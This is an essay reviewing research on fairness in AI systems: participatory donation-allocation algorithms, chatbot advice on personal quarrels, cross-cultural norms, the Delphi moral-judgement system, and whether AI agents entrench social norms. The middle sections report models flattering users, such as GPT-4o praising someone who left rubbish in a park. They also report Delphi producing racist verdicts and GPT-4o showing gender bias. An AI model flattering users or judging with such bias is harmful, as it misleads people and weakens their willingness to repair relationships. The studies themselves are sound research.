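| Staff (46) | Pantry | Shelter | School |
| Recipient organisations (24) | Shelter | School | Pantry |
| Volunteers (19) | Shelter | Pantry | School |
| Donors (11) | School | Shelter | Pantry |

The shelter wins with 143 points, ahead of the pantry with 111 and the school with 46. If only first choices counted, the pantry would win by 46 votes to 43, although two of the four groups put it last. A dispatcher sees the twelve organisations with the most points and each group's average ranking of them, then makes the final decision.

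To test the system, Lee and colleagues ran it on the records of 1,760 donations from five months of 2018.

| | Dispatchers' choices | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

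The models spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poor areas without lengthening the drives. Choosing recipients at random would have spread donations even more evenly, with an index of 32, but wouldn't have favoured poor areas. This was a simulation, so it can't show whether every organisation would have accepted the food. The models were compared only with random choice and with busy dispatchers, who tended to pick organisations they had used recently. A formula written by the staff alone might have done just as well, so the improvement may come more from having a consistent rule than from participation.

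The evidence that participation changed people's views is more direct. In interviews, all participants said including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. Staff had assumed volunteers cared most about short drives, and were surprised to find that some gave recipients' needs equal weight. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most, such as poverty. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it.

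The participants had volunteered for a long study, and only 15 completed every session. None of the people who eat the food took part, partly because the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of recipient organisations represented them.

### Working out what "fair" means in the case at hand

People's models also depended on how the researchers asked. One staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote a rule, but put travel time first when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. A man from a recipient organisation trusted his written rule over the learned model, even though the rule matched 76% of his later choices and the learned model 90%. Both methods can shape a person's view as well as record it. A volunteer who had favoured small organisations in some comparisons and large ones in others decided, while writing a rule, that size shouldn't matter.

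Philosophers call the result of this kind of adjustment, in which a person revises principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, "reflective equilibrium". Jonker and colleagues propose that a program should take part in the process. They describe a hypothetical negotiation adviser that prompts its user to choose between equity, equality and need, then tracks the offers and raises any doubts.

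In their example, the user is better off than the other party and chooses need as the standard of fairness, so the adviser highlights deals that give the other party more. When the other party turns down a generous offer, the adviser points out that this party seems to be aiming for equal gains. The user asks about it and learns that the offer hurt the other party's pride. The user then adds a side job that the other party can do in return, which makes the deal fair by both standards.

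The program detected a pattern in the offers, but the user had to talk to someone to find out what it meant. A program could not easily infer need from the offers alone, because a person in great need may accept almost anything. But the example is invented, and people might just click on the first definition of fairness and never think about it again.

Leaving real people out would be cheaper. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 1,100 computer-generated dilemmas. Two copies of the model took opposing roles, such as cutting costs and maximising quality, and received no reward if they failed to agree. The training substantially improved the model's ability to resolve such conflicts, so the model might be a better mediator. But generated dilemmas couldn't have shown that the food charity's volunteers minded long drives less than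 the staff thought.

### Advice that flatters the user

Most research on advice about personal conflicts uses posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers judge who was at fault. It has thousands of real quarrels, each with many verdicts. But the readers hear only one side, and they don't represent people in general.

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that models sided with about half of the writers whom the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. The technology news site The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable", and blamed the park.

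Cheng and colleagues measured the effects of such replies in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a post the forum had condemned, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved. Those who read the approving reply were 28% less willing to repair the relationship in one experiment and 21% less in the other. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own, and the drop was 10%, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

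The result for real quarrels is probably the best guide to ordinary use, because those participants had a real relationship at stake. The effect was modest, but it came from a single conversation. The experiments measured what people intended and wrote, not whether they made up with anyone.

Labelling the advice as AI-written would probably not help much. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed that an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement of the quarrel about as much. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no detectable difference to that judgement either. Changing the content of the replies seems more promising, because the flattering ones were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

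The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so the difference in people's willingness to apologise may be partly due to criticism increasing it, as well as flattery reducing it. A neutral reply would have helped to separate the two effects, but Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. A chatbot that doesn't take sides may therefore still leave the man feeling that he was right.

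### The same quarrel told differently

A model's verdict can also depend on how the user tells the story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four models judged 2,939 forum posts and several rewritten versions of each, making 129,156 judgements in total. Small changes, such as a different irrelevant detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about the same rate as when the models judged an unchanged post again. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%.

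The figure was 27.3% for third-person versions and 21.3% for first-person versions that only removed the forum's style and vocabulary. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from making the story sound less like a forum post. The study didn't test people on the rewritten versions, so they may be just as inconsistent.

Across all the posts, adding a line of self-justification slightly increased the share of verdicts against the writer. In one post, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed nobody in the original version. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

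The form of the request mattered even more. On a sample of 1,200 cases, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the models put all the blame on the writer 38.2% of the time when they had to choose a verdict and then explain it. When the models received just the story, with no instructions, the figure fell to 9.2%, and they mostly offered support and practical advice instead. Another model sorted these free-form replies into verdicts, which is imprecise, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain so large a drop. People usually talk to chatbots in this open-ended way, so a model can give stern verdicts in a test and still reassure nearly everyone who asks it for advice.

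Irrelevant material in a prompt can change a model's verdict on a quarrel. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 short texts and images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a description of a picnic or a foul smell. They placed the texts before 250 forum posts and measured how the probability of each verdict changed. The average shift was as large as 28 percentage points for some combinations of model and verdict. The shifts had no consistent direction, so a designer couldn't simply correct for them. Three of the four models were very small, and larger ones may be less affected.

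All the models in these two studies are now old, but a designer can run the same checks on any model. An adviser could retell the user's story from the sister's side and judge both versions several times. If the verdicts differ, it has good reason not to sound certain. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, rewriting a post was most likely to change a model's verdict when the model had given inconsistent verdicts on the original.

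### When people disagree

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested whether models reflect disagreement among people. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the forum, with 51,776 human judgements, and asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given. They then compared how often people and models judged the behaviour in each dilemma acceptable. The GPT models came closest, with an average gap of 25 percentage points, and combining all ten models into a panel reduced this to 22. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the gap was about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel.

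Part of this pattern arises because a model that always answers "acceptable" is off by 5 points when 95% of people agree with it and by 45 points when 55% do. The models did tend to repeat one verdict, usually "acceptable", so asking the same model many times is a poor way to find out how much people disagree. Asking it directly what share of people would object may work better, since models predict average ratings of everyday norms well.

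The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The man who missed the dinner might therefore hear more about his right to set his own priorities and less about what his sister had hoped for.

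Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by giving the model a different set of values for each answer, drawn according to how often people mention them on that topic. The gap fell from 22 points to 8 on average, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. The values came from comments on the same dilemmas, so the method might work less well on new ones.

Telling people about disagreement affects them too. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026), 2,159 people each judged two of 135 forum dilemmas. Without seeing any arguments, they were then shown how the forum's readers had split, how certain each side had sounded, both, or neither, and judged again.

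| Information shown | Changed their verdict or became less sure | Became more sure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How readers split | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The last column leaves out judgements that people already held with the highest confidence. Among people who saw only the split, 27.3% of those in the minority wavered, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority. When people saw both kinds of information, 4.0% of those in the majority wavered if their own side was at least as certain as the other, compared with 11.7% if it was less certain. Which side was more certain made little difference to those in the minority.

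Chen and colleagues leave open whether people should change their minds for such reasons. The majority may have noticed something that a person missed, or it may share a mistake. The participants were judging strangers' conflicts, and people may be more stubborn about their own.

### What should an adviser report?

An adviser could tell the man what most people would think, how far people disagree, or what its own judgement is.

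The common view is most useful when nearly everyone agrees. The person with the rubbish needed to know that other visitors expect people to take their rubbish home. Models also match the forum's verdicts best in these cases, so it is harder to excuse an adviser that withholds the answer to please its user. But the common view of a missed birthday may not be the sister's view, particularly if her family considers birthdays very important.

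When opinion is divided, reporting only the majority view would make the sister's complaint look less reasonable than it is. Reporting how opinion divides corrects this, but can still mislead the man. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that if he were told 60% of people would side with him, he could become more confident, and so perhaps less willing to apologise, even though 40% would side with his sister. An accurate statistic can therefore have much the same effect as flattery. The adviser should at least explain why people take her side, since a percentage doesn't give him any reasons to consider or answer.

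An adviser that uses its own judgement can consider details of a quarrel that no poll covers. If someone didn't turn up, for example, it can ask whether he had promised to come, whether he called, and whether it has happened before. It can also disagree with a majority that is wrong, and the user can challenge its reasons. However, a model's judgement may change with the wording of the story, favour the user and reflect a narrow set of values. A popular model could also repeat the same mistake in millions of quarrels, whereas friends and relatives make different mistakes.

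These options can be combined. Where agreement is strong, the adviser should state the common view plainly, even when it goes against the user. Where people are divided, it should give the best reasons on each side before any numbers. If the user wants the adviser's own judgement, it can add that and say which facts would change it. None of the studies compared these kinds of answer, so these recommendations rest on a judgement about their likely effects.

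In every case, the adviser should ask the man early how the sister would describe what happened. His guess might be wrong, but the question at least brings her point of view into the conversation. It also helps to separate who was right from what to do next, since the man may have had a good excuse for missing the dinner and still owe her a phone call.

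## Whose norms should an agent follow, and what if a norm is unjust?

An adviser that tells people what most others think has to decide whose views to count. Majority opinion can differ greatly between societies, even on something as simple as how to split a sum of money.

### How far norms differ

Economists used to run the ultimatum game almost entirely with university students, who made similar offers in every country. In *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran it in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, where 564 pairs divided sums worth at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum to 58%, compared with 40% to 50% in industrialised societies.

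| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected | Related custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | Families share and trade little with others |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | Hunters share meat, but often reluctantly |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | Accepting a large gift puts the receiver in debt |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters give their catch to other households |
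| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 58% | Tested only with invented offers | Whalers divide each catch into set shares |

Average offers were higher in societies where people's livelihoods depend more on cooperating outside the family, and in those that ranked higher on a combined measure of market trade and the size and political complexity of settlements. Together, these two measures accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies. The field researchers ranked the societies by their own judgement, and Henrich and colleagues say they can't tell the direction of causation. A player's own wealth, age or schooling mostly didn't predict their offer, so an agent couldn't have guessed it from a personal profile.

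People who make low offers can still have norms. Henrich (2016), in *Do Markets Make Us Fair Trusting*, points out that these games involve cash and passing encounters, and that people who keep the money are favouring their family and local network over strangers. An agent that judged the Machiguenga by their offers alone would wrongly conclude that they care about nobody else.

Societies differ much less over everyday manners. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies for *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Participants rated how appropriate 15 acts, such as crying or flirting, were in ten situations, such as a funeral or a bus ride. Ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. Knowing the situation therefore helps an agent judge how to behave more than knowing the country does.

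The main predictor of the remaining differences was what the researchers call individualistic morality, the priority people give to care, fairness and liberty over loyalty, authority and purity. They measured it with questions such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. It accounted for 57% of the variation in how permissive societies were overall. More individualistic societies were more tolerant of vulgar acts but stricter about inconsiderate ones.

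The survey probably understates how much norms differ. The participants' average age was 27, and more than half were students. Everyone rated the same 15 acts, so the results can't reveal customs that exist in only a few places, such as avoiding the number four in Japan. Eriksson and colleagues also didn't study settings where rank matters.

### Who is in the story

An agent that adapts to culture has to use information about people without stereotyping them. Weng, Alzughbi and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4o in *Strangers in a new culture see only what they know*. They wrote eight short exchanges between people from different countries, then varied the stated ages, genders and nationalities to make 512 versions. In half of them, one person broke the other's cultural expectations. In one exchange, someone reports a possible mistake in a contract, and the other person replies that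 they won't question the human resources supervisor's work.

GPT-4o detected 92 of the 256 violations, with one false positive. It detected 47% of violations between two men but only 31% between a man and a woman, although the messages were the same. It also detected 47% when both people were aged 40 to 59, but 25% when a younger person wrote first to an older one. The researchers intended neither age nor gender to matter. Age could matter where people defer to their elders, so the gender result is clearer evidence of bias.

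The share of violations that GPT-4o noticed ranged from 0% to 75% across pairs of nationalities, partly because the pairs appeared in different exchanges. GPT-4o noticed no violations between people from India and Mexico, but those pairs appeared only in exchanges about tolerating uncertainty, where the model missed nearly every violation regardless of nationality.

### Delphi and the average opinion

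A perfect record of what each society accepts wouldn't show whether those norms are right. This problem became public in October 2021, when the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a program that makes moral judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes how its developers trained it on 1.7 million judgements that paid online workers had made for earlier datasets. Delphi labels helping a friend as good, but helping a friend spread fake news as bad.

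Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, report that Delphi matched the workers' judgements in 92.8% of situations it hadn't seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi because it had trained on judgements from the same collection. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors to the website soon found they could easily get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts. The site added a disclaimer within days.

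Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, questioned the developers' claim that the judgements were diverse. Where the source datasets gave details of the workers, most were white and American. The data also mixed moral judgements with other kinds of advice. For example, Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk if you have a soy allergy, which is unwise but not really a moral wrong.

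A deeper objection in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) is that a program that calls an act wrong tells people what they ought to do, whereas a survey can simply describe opinions. The paper compares Delphi with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, but the ox had a true weight to compare it with, whereas the average moral opinion may simply be a widespread prejudice. In some parts of Europe, most people hold views hostile to Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn that discrimination is acceptable. People also have no one to argue with about the model's average opinion, because no single person holds it or answers for it.

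The comparison with the ox, like LaCroix's objection to moral benchmarks, is weaker when applied to manners, because the neighbours' expectations largely settle whether mowing the lawn at midnight is rude. They don't settle whether a family deserves equal treatment. Delphi answers both kinds of question in the same form, so a user can't tell whether "it's wrong" means that an act breaks a custom or that it is unjust.

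In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a prediction of American participants' judgements, which they don't necessarily endorse. They also report failures, such as Delphi classing eating with the left hand in India as normal, although people there consider it unclean. They tested about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right. Delphi's output disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and with 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people. When the statements said that the groups *should* have these rights, the overall figure fell to 0.2%, so Delphi had evidently learned something about how people think the world should be, as well as how it is.

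Delphi's developers defend learning from ordinary judgements as one half of Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. Delphi supplies only the judgements, so they also built a hybrid that adds ten general moral rules, such as the rule against killing, and looks for the verdict that best fits both. The hybrid answers part of the criticism, since a rule can override a popular prejudice and a critic can inspect how it reached its verdict. But the developers still choose the rules, and the people affected have no say in them.

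Tests of newer models often have the same gap. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the tests focus mainly on agreement with human judgements.

### A dinner where people sit by status

Suppose a village association asks an agent to plan the seating for its yearly dinner. By custom, the elders sit nearest the host, while families descended from servants sit by the door and eat last.

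An agent that follows local norms by default keeps both customs. The best argument for this default is that outsiders often misunderstand customs. Among the Au, for example, an agent that gave someone a very large share to be generous could leave that person with an unwelcome debt. A software company in another country also has little authority to change a village's customs. These are good reasons to leave the elders where they are. But the agent would also put the same families by the door every year, whereas a human organiser might occasionally make an exception.

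It can also be unclear whose norms count as local. In Conambo, a community in Ecuador, the Achuar and the Quichua live together and often intermarry. Henrich and colleagues paired players from the two groups at random, yet Achuar proposers offered 43% on average and Quichua proposers 25%. The families by the door may likewise have their own view of the village's custom.

With contractualist methods, the agent would look for principles that people in different groups could agree to. Young villagers could accept the elders' privilege because they can expect to enjoy it one day. The servants' descendants cannot change their ancestry, so they have a strong reason to reject the rule that puts them by the door. The agent would give serious weight to the objections of those who lose out, but it has to work out what they would say. If it learned mainly from Americans, it may imagine villagers who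 reason like Americans and object to the elders' seats as well.

A designer could instead give every agent a fixed core of rules and let it adapt everything else to local custom. A rule against treating people as inferior because of their birth would protect the families and leave the elders' seats alone. People could read and criticise such rules in advance. But it is hard to decide how much the core should cover. A rule against killing would not affect seating, while a ban on all ranking by status would take away the elders' seats. Whoever writes the core makes this decision for every village that uses the agent.

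Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that AI systems should represent the reasons behind values and norms. A ranking of preferences shows what people choose but not why. If a society goes from accepting slavery to rejecting it, the ranking shows only that preferences have changed, not that the change was progress. Written principles can be too vague to guide a decision. For example, "be helpful" doesn't settle whether a system should give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse or explain the material.

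Their alternative, "thick models of value", places some structure on what counts as a value or norm, how it is justified and what would improve it. One value improves on another if, for example, it corrects an omission in the other. If the villagers say they seat the elders in front to honour them and help them hear, the agent can serve the same purposes in a new hall where the best seats are elsewhere. If they say the point of the dinner is to thank everyone who has served the village, the agent can point out that this includes the families by the door.

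Edelman and colleagues describe an experiment by Klingefjord and colleagues that tried something similar. A language model interviewed Americans about questions such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It recorded what they thought deserved attention, such as whether she could talk to someone with more experience, instead of their position on abortion. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another. Of the participants, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the resulting values are right or that people in a more hierarchical society would accept the process. Edelman and colleagues concede that their approach is still mostly theoretical.

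Unjust customs have reasons behind them too. Some villagers may sincerely believe that the servants' descendants belong by the door. A model of reasons therefore needs a standard for rejecting some of them, and the most promising one is whether the people disadvantaged by a custom could accept the reason for it. This suggests combining the approaches, so that an agent follows local custom by default, keeps to a few fixed limits against serious wrongs, and examines the reasons when a custom puts some people below others.

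At the dinner, the agent could seat the elders in front and assign everyone else's places by lot. It should do this openly. If it explains the change and leaves the association free to make its own plan, the villagers can argue with it, which Talat and colleagues consider essential to ethics.

### Would agents hold present norms in place?

Talat and colleagues also argue that moral views improve through dissent, as they did when people came to reject slavery. A model trained on past judgements can at best reproduce the views of one population at one time. Many agents acting on those views could hide how many people already disagree, which would make change harder.

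Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of hosts in a region want to stop seating guests by status, but agents plan half of all dinners and always choose the majority's arrangement. Only 10% of dinners then have the new seating. A host who would switch after seeing it at 15% of dinners keeps the old custom, although the new seating would have passed 15% if every host who wanted it had used it.

The survey by Eriksson and colleagues offers some indirect evidence for this mechanism. People rated acts as more appropriate when they thought them more common, with a correlation of 0.84. Some people may infer that an act is acceptable because it is common, but acts also become common because people accept them. We therefore can't tell from the correlation how strongly agents' behaviour would affect norms.

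The survey also suggests that everyday norms change slowly. Eriksson and colleagues compared ratings from 22 societies with ratings from about twenty years earlier and found only small changes. Crying became more acceptable in all 22, but by an average of just 0.56 points on a six-point scale. An agent whose manners were twenty years out of date would therefore seldom seem rude. But the survey covered acts such as laughing and eating, and slow change in manners is no reason to delay ending an unjust custom.

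Agents could also speed up changes in norms. A company can update all its agents at once, and an agent could tell hosts that a fifth of them would prefer a different arrangement, which could correct the kind of mistake the landlords made about one another. But a company's mistakes would spread just as quickly, and the company would have great influence over which norms change.

Designers can reduce the risk that agents entrench existing norms by preventing them from treating one another's choices as evidence of what people want. If half of all dinners follow an old seating plan because agents chose it, those dinners are not evidence of what the hosts would have chosen.
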